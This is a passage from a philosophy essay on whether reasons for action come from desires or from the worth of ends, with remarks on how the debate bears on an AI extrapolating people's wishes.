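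Quinn's example matters for extrapolation because D should contain only desires, and if other dispositions get into it, facts and logic might not remove them. An AI that inferred people's ends from their behaviour might fill this man's house with radios. But the example doesn't show that ends need worth of their own, since it fits equally well with the view that a person must at least like what she pursues.

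### Whether taking the means requires a worthwhile end

Suppose a woman says she wants to learn Italian but never opens her textbook. She seems to be failing to take the means to her end. But if her ends are whatever she pursues, learning Italian was never one of them, and she hasn't failed at anything. To criticise her, we have to suppose that she should still pursue the end when she doesn't feel like studying. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), Korsgaard argues that this can be true only if something makes the end a reason for her. Sobel quotes her objection that on a Humean account it is "impossible to see how" instrumental principles "could function as requirements or guides".

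Sobel thinks she is clearly wrong about this, because subjectivists don't define a person's ends by what that person does. They can criticise the woman just as they criticise a smoker who most wants to quit but lights a cigarette anyway.

As Sobel reports, Korsgaard also objects that a subjectivist who says "take the means to your ends, whether you feel like it or not" has accepted a command that doesn't depend on anybody's desires. The subjectivist then seems to have no principled way to reject other such commands, such as one to help people in distress. Sobel answers that having a reason to learn Italian partly consists in having a reason to open the book, so no extra command is needed. Even if an extra command were needed, it would differ from the command to help, because taking the means serves a person's own concerns, whatever they are, and helping strangers may not.

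Donald Hubin replies that instrumental norms need no further ground, because explanation has to stop somewhere in every theory. An objectivist who says that people should pursue what is worth pursuing can't defend this by naming a further worthwhile thing that they would achieve, because that defence relies on the same norm. Both sides therefore rely on an unexplained norm, but this doesn't show that the subjectivist has stopped explaining in the right place. The objectivist may say that agony obviously gives a reason to avoid it, and that it is far from obvious that Ann's joyless wish to count grass gives her a reason to do anything.

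Raz (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality*, sides with the objectivist. He thinks the value of an action gives people reasons to perform it, and that merely having an end gives them no reason to achieve it or to take the means. On his view, someone who has a reason to do something, and no stronger reason against it, also has a reason to follow any one of the plans that would help her do it. The woman therefore has a reason to open her book if learning Italian is worthwhile, but adopting the goal doesn't give her one if it isn't.

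Raz still has to explain why people who neglect their ends often seem irrational. He says people who have a goal believe it is worth pursuing, and so believe they have reasons to take steps towards it. If they do nothing when the time comes, they fail to respond to what they see as reasons, much as someone might ignore good evidence. He notes that delay is often harmless. A smoker who has decided he must quit all at once need not be irrational if he keeps smoking while he works up the nerve.

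This explanation doesn't fit Ann if she sees nothing worthwhile in counting grass. John Broome used to hold a view that seems to fit her better, on which a person ought to intend whatever she believes is necessary for her ends. If Ann intends to count grass, believes that she has to take the bus to do it, and doesn't intend to take the bus, something is wrong with the combination. But she can fix it by giving up her intention to count grass, so the criticism doesn't imply that she ought to take the bus.

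Raz argued that the view does give her a reason to catch it, though she could satisfy the same reason by giving up her end. If she ought to avoid the combination, he thinks, she has a reason to do anything that would avoid it. Broome replied that a reason to avoid something isn't a reason to do everything that would avoid it. Someone with a reason not to be hungry this afternoon could avoid hunger by eating the lunch in front of her or by killing herself, but she plainly has no reason to kill herself. Raz suggested in response that she may have such a reason, but one so weak beside her reasons to live that mentioning it would be misleading.

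By then Broome had given up the claim that people *ought* to intend the means. Raz reports that Broome now speaks of what rationality requires, and that such requirements need not give anyone reasons. An objectivist could use this distinction to call Ann muddled while denying that she has any reason to go to the park.

If Raz is right, idealisation can make someone's ends and means fit together without giving her a reason to pursue either. When Yudkowsky's AI works out that Fred should open box B to get the diamond, on Raz's view Fred has a reason to open it only if the diamond, or something else about getting it, is worthwhile. If Hubin is right, it is enough that Fred really wants the diamond.

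### Mixed views

Some philosophers hold that some reasons come from desires and others from the worth of ends. Heathwood names Ruth Chang as a defender of this hybrid view. He adds that T. M. Scanlon and Raz come close to holding that all reasons come from the worth of ends, but allow that desires give reasons in what Scanlon calls "special, rather trivial cases". A taste for chocolate is plausibly such a case, because preferring it to vanilla seems to give someone a reason to choose it, even though few people think chocolate is worth more.

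Heathwood himself thinks an objectivist can explain tastes without making an exception. On his account, pleasure gives people reasons, and an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while she is having it. The reason comes from the whole pleasant state, of which the desire is only one part.

Sobel objects that the desire alone seems to provide the reason. Heathwood says that if two people taste the same chocolate and only one wants the taste, only she has a reason to eat it. He agrees that nothing in the taste itself makes it right to want it. Sobel thinks objectivists who concede this will find it hard to limit the concession to taste. They have to explain why desires give reasons about ice cream but not about careers. Chang has argued that a mixed view needn't be disunited, but Sobel remains sceptical.

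The objectivist can answer that careers differ from ice cream because a person can be wrong about whether a career is worthwhile. That is fair, but most choices involve both worth and taste. A woman choosing between medicine and music may think both worth doing and still need to know which she would like more. Her desires could settle the choice even if they would give her no reason to spend her life on something worthless.

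On a mixed view, someone's extrapolated wish could give her a reason directly if it were only a matter of taste. A wish about what is worth doing would at best be evidence on that question, and the idealised person could be mistaken. The extrapolation procedure wouldn't show which kind of wish it had produced, so its designer would need a separate way to tell them apart.

### Views with a minimal core

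In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes the Critical Present-aim Theory, which gives desires a far larger role than his later view does. On this theory, people who know the facts and are thinking clearly have most reason to do what would best fulfil their present desires, provided that those desires are not irrational. They may care about different things, and may even put a cause or a friend above their own interests. Only a few desires count as irrational, such as wanting pain that one will intensely dislike and that will do no good, or not caring about future pain because it will come on a Tuesday.

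Desires that fail this test can still matter indirectly. Parfit gives the example of a claustrophobic person who knows she is in no danger. Her desire to get out may be irrational, but it makes her hate being shut in, and that gives her a good reason to leave.

This would be a small addition to an idealisation. The designer would supply facts and remove errors as before, then strike out the few irrational desires and perhaps require some concern to avoid pain. Ann could still count grass, and the woman could still choose between medicine and music. But the addition would have fixed content, which the designer would include because of what pain is like, not because anyone's desires had led to it.

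Defenders of a minimal view must also specify whose pain the core includes. If it only requires people to care about their own pain, an idealised Caligula can satisfy it and carry on torturing people. Parfit considers adding that everyone is rationally required to care about morality and the needs of others, which would give Caligula a reason to stop, no matter what he wanted. He leaves this open because he thinks people who accept the rest of the theory could reasonably accept or reject the addition.
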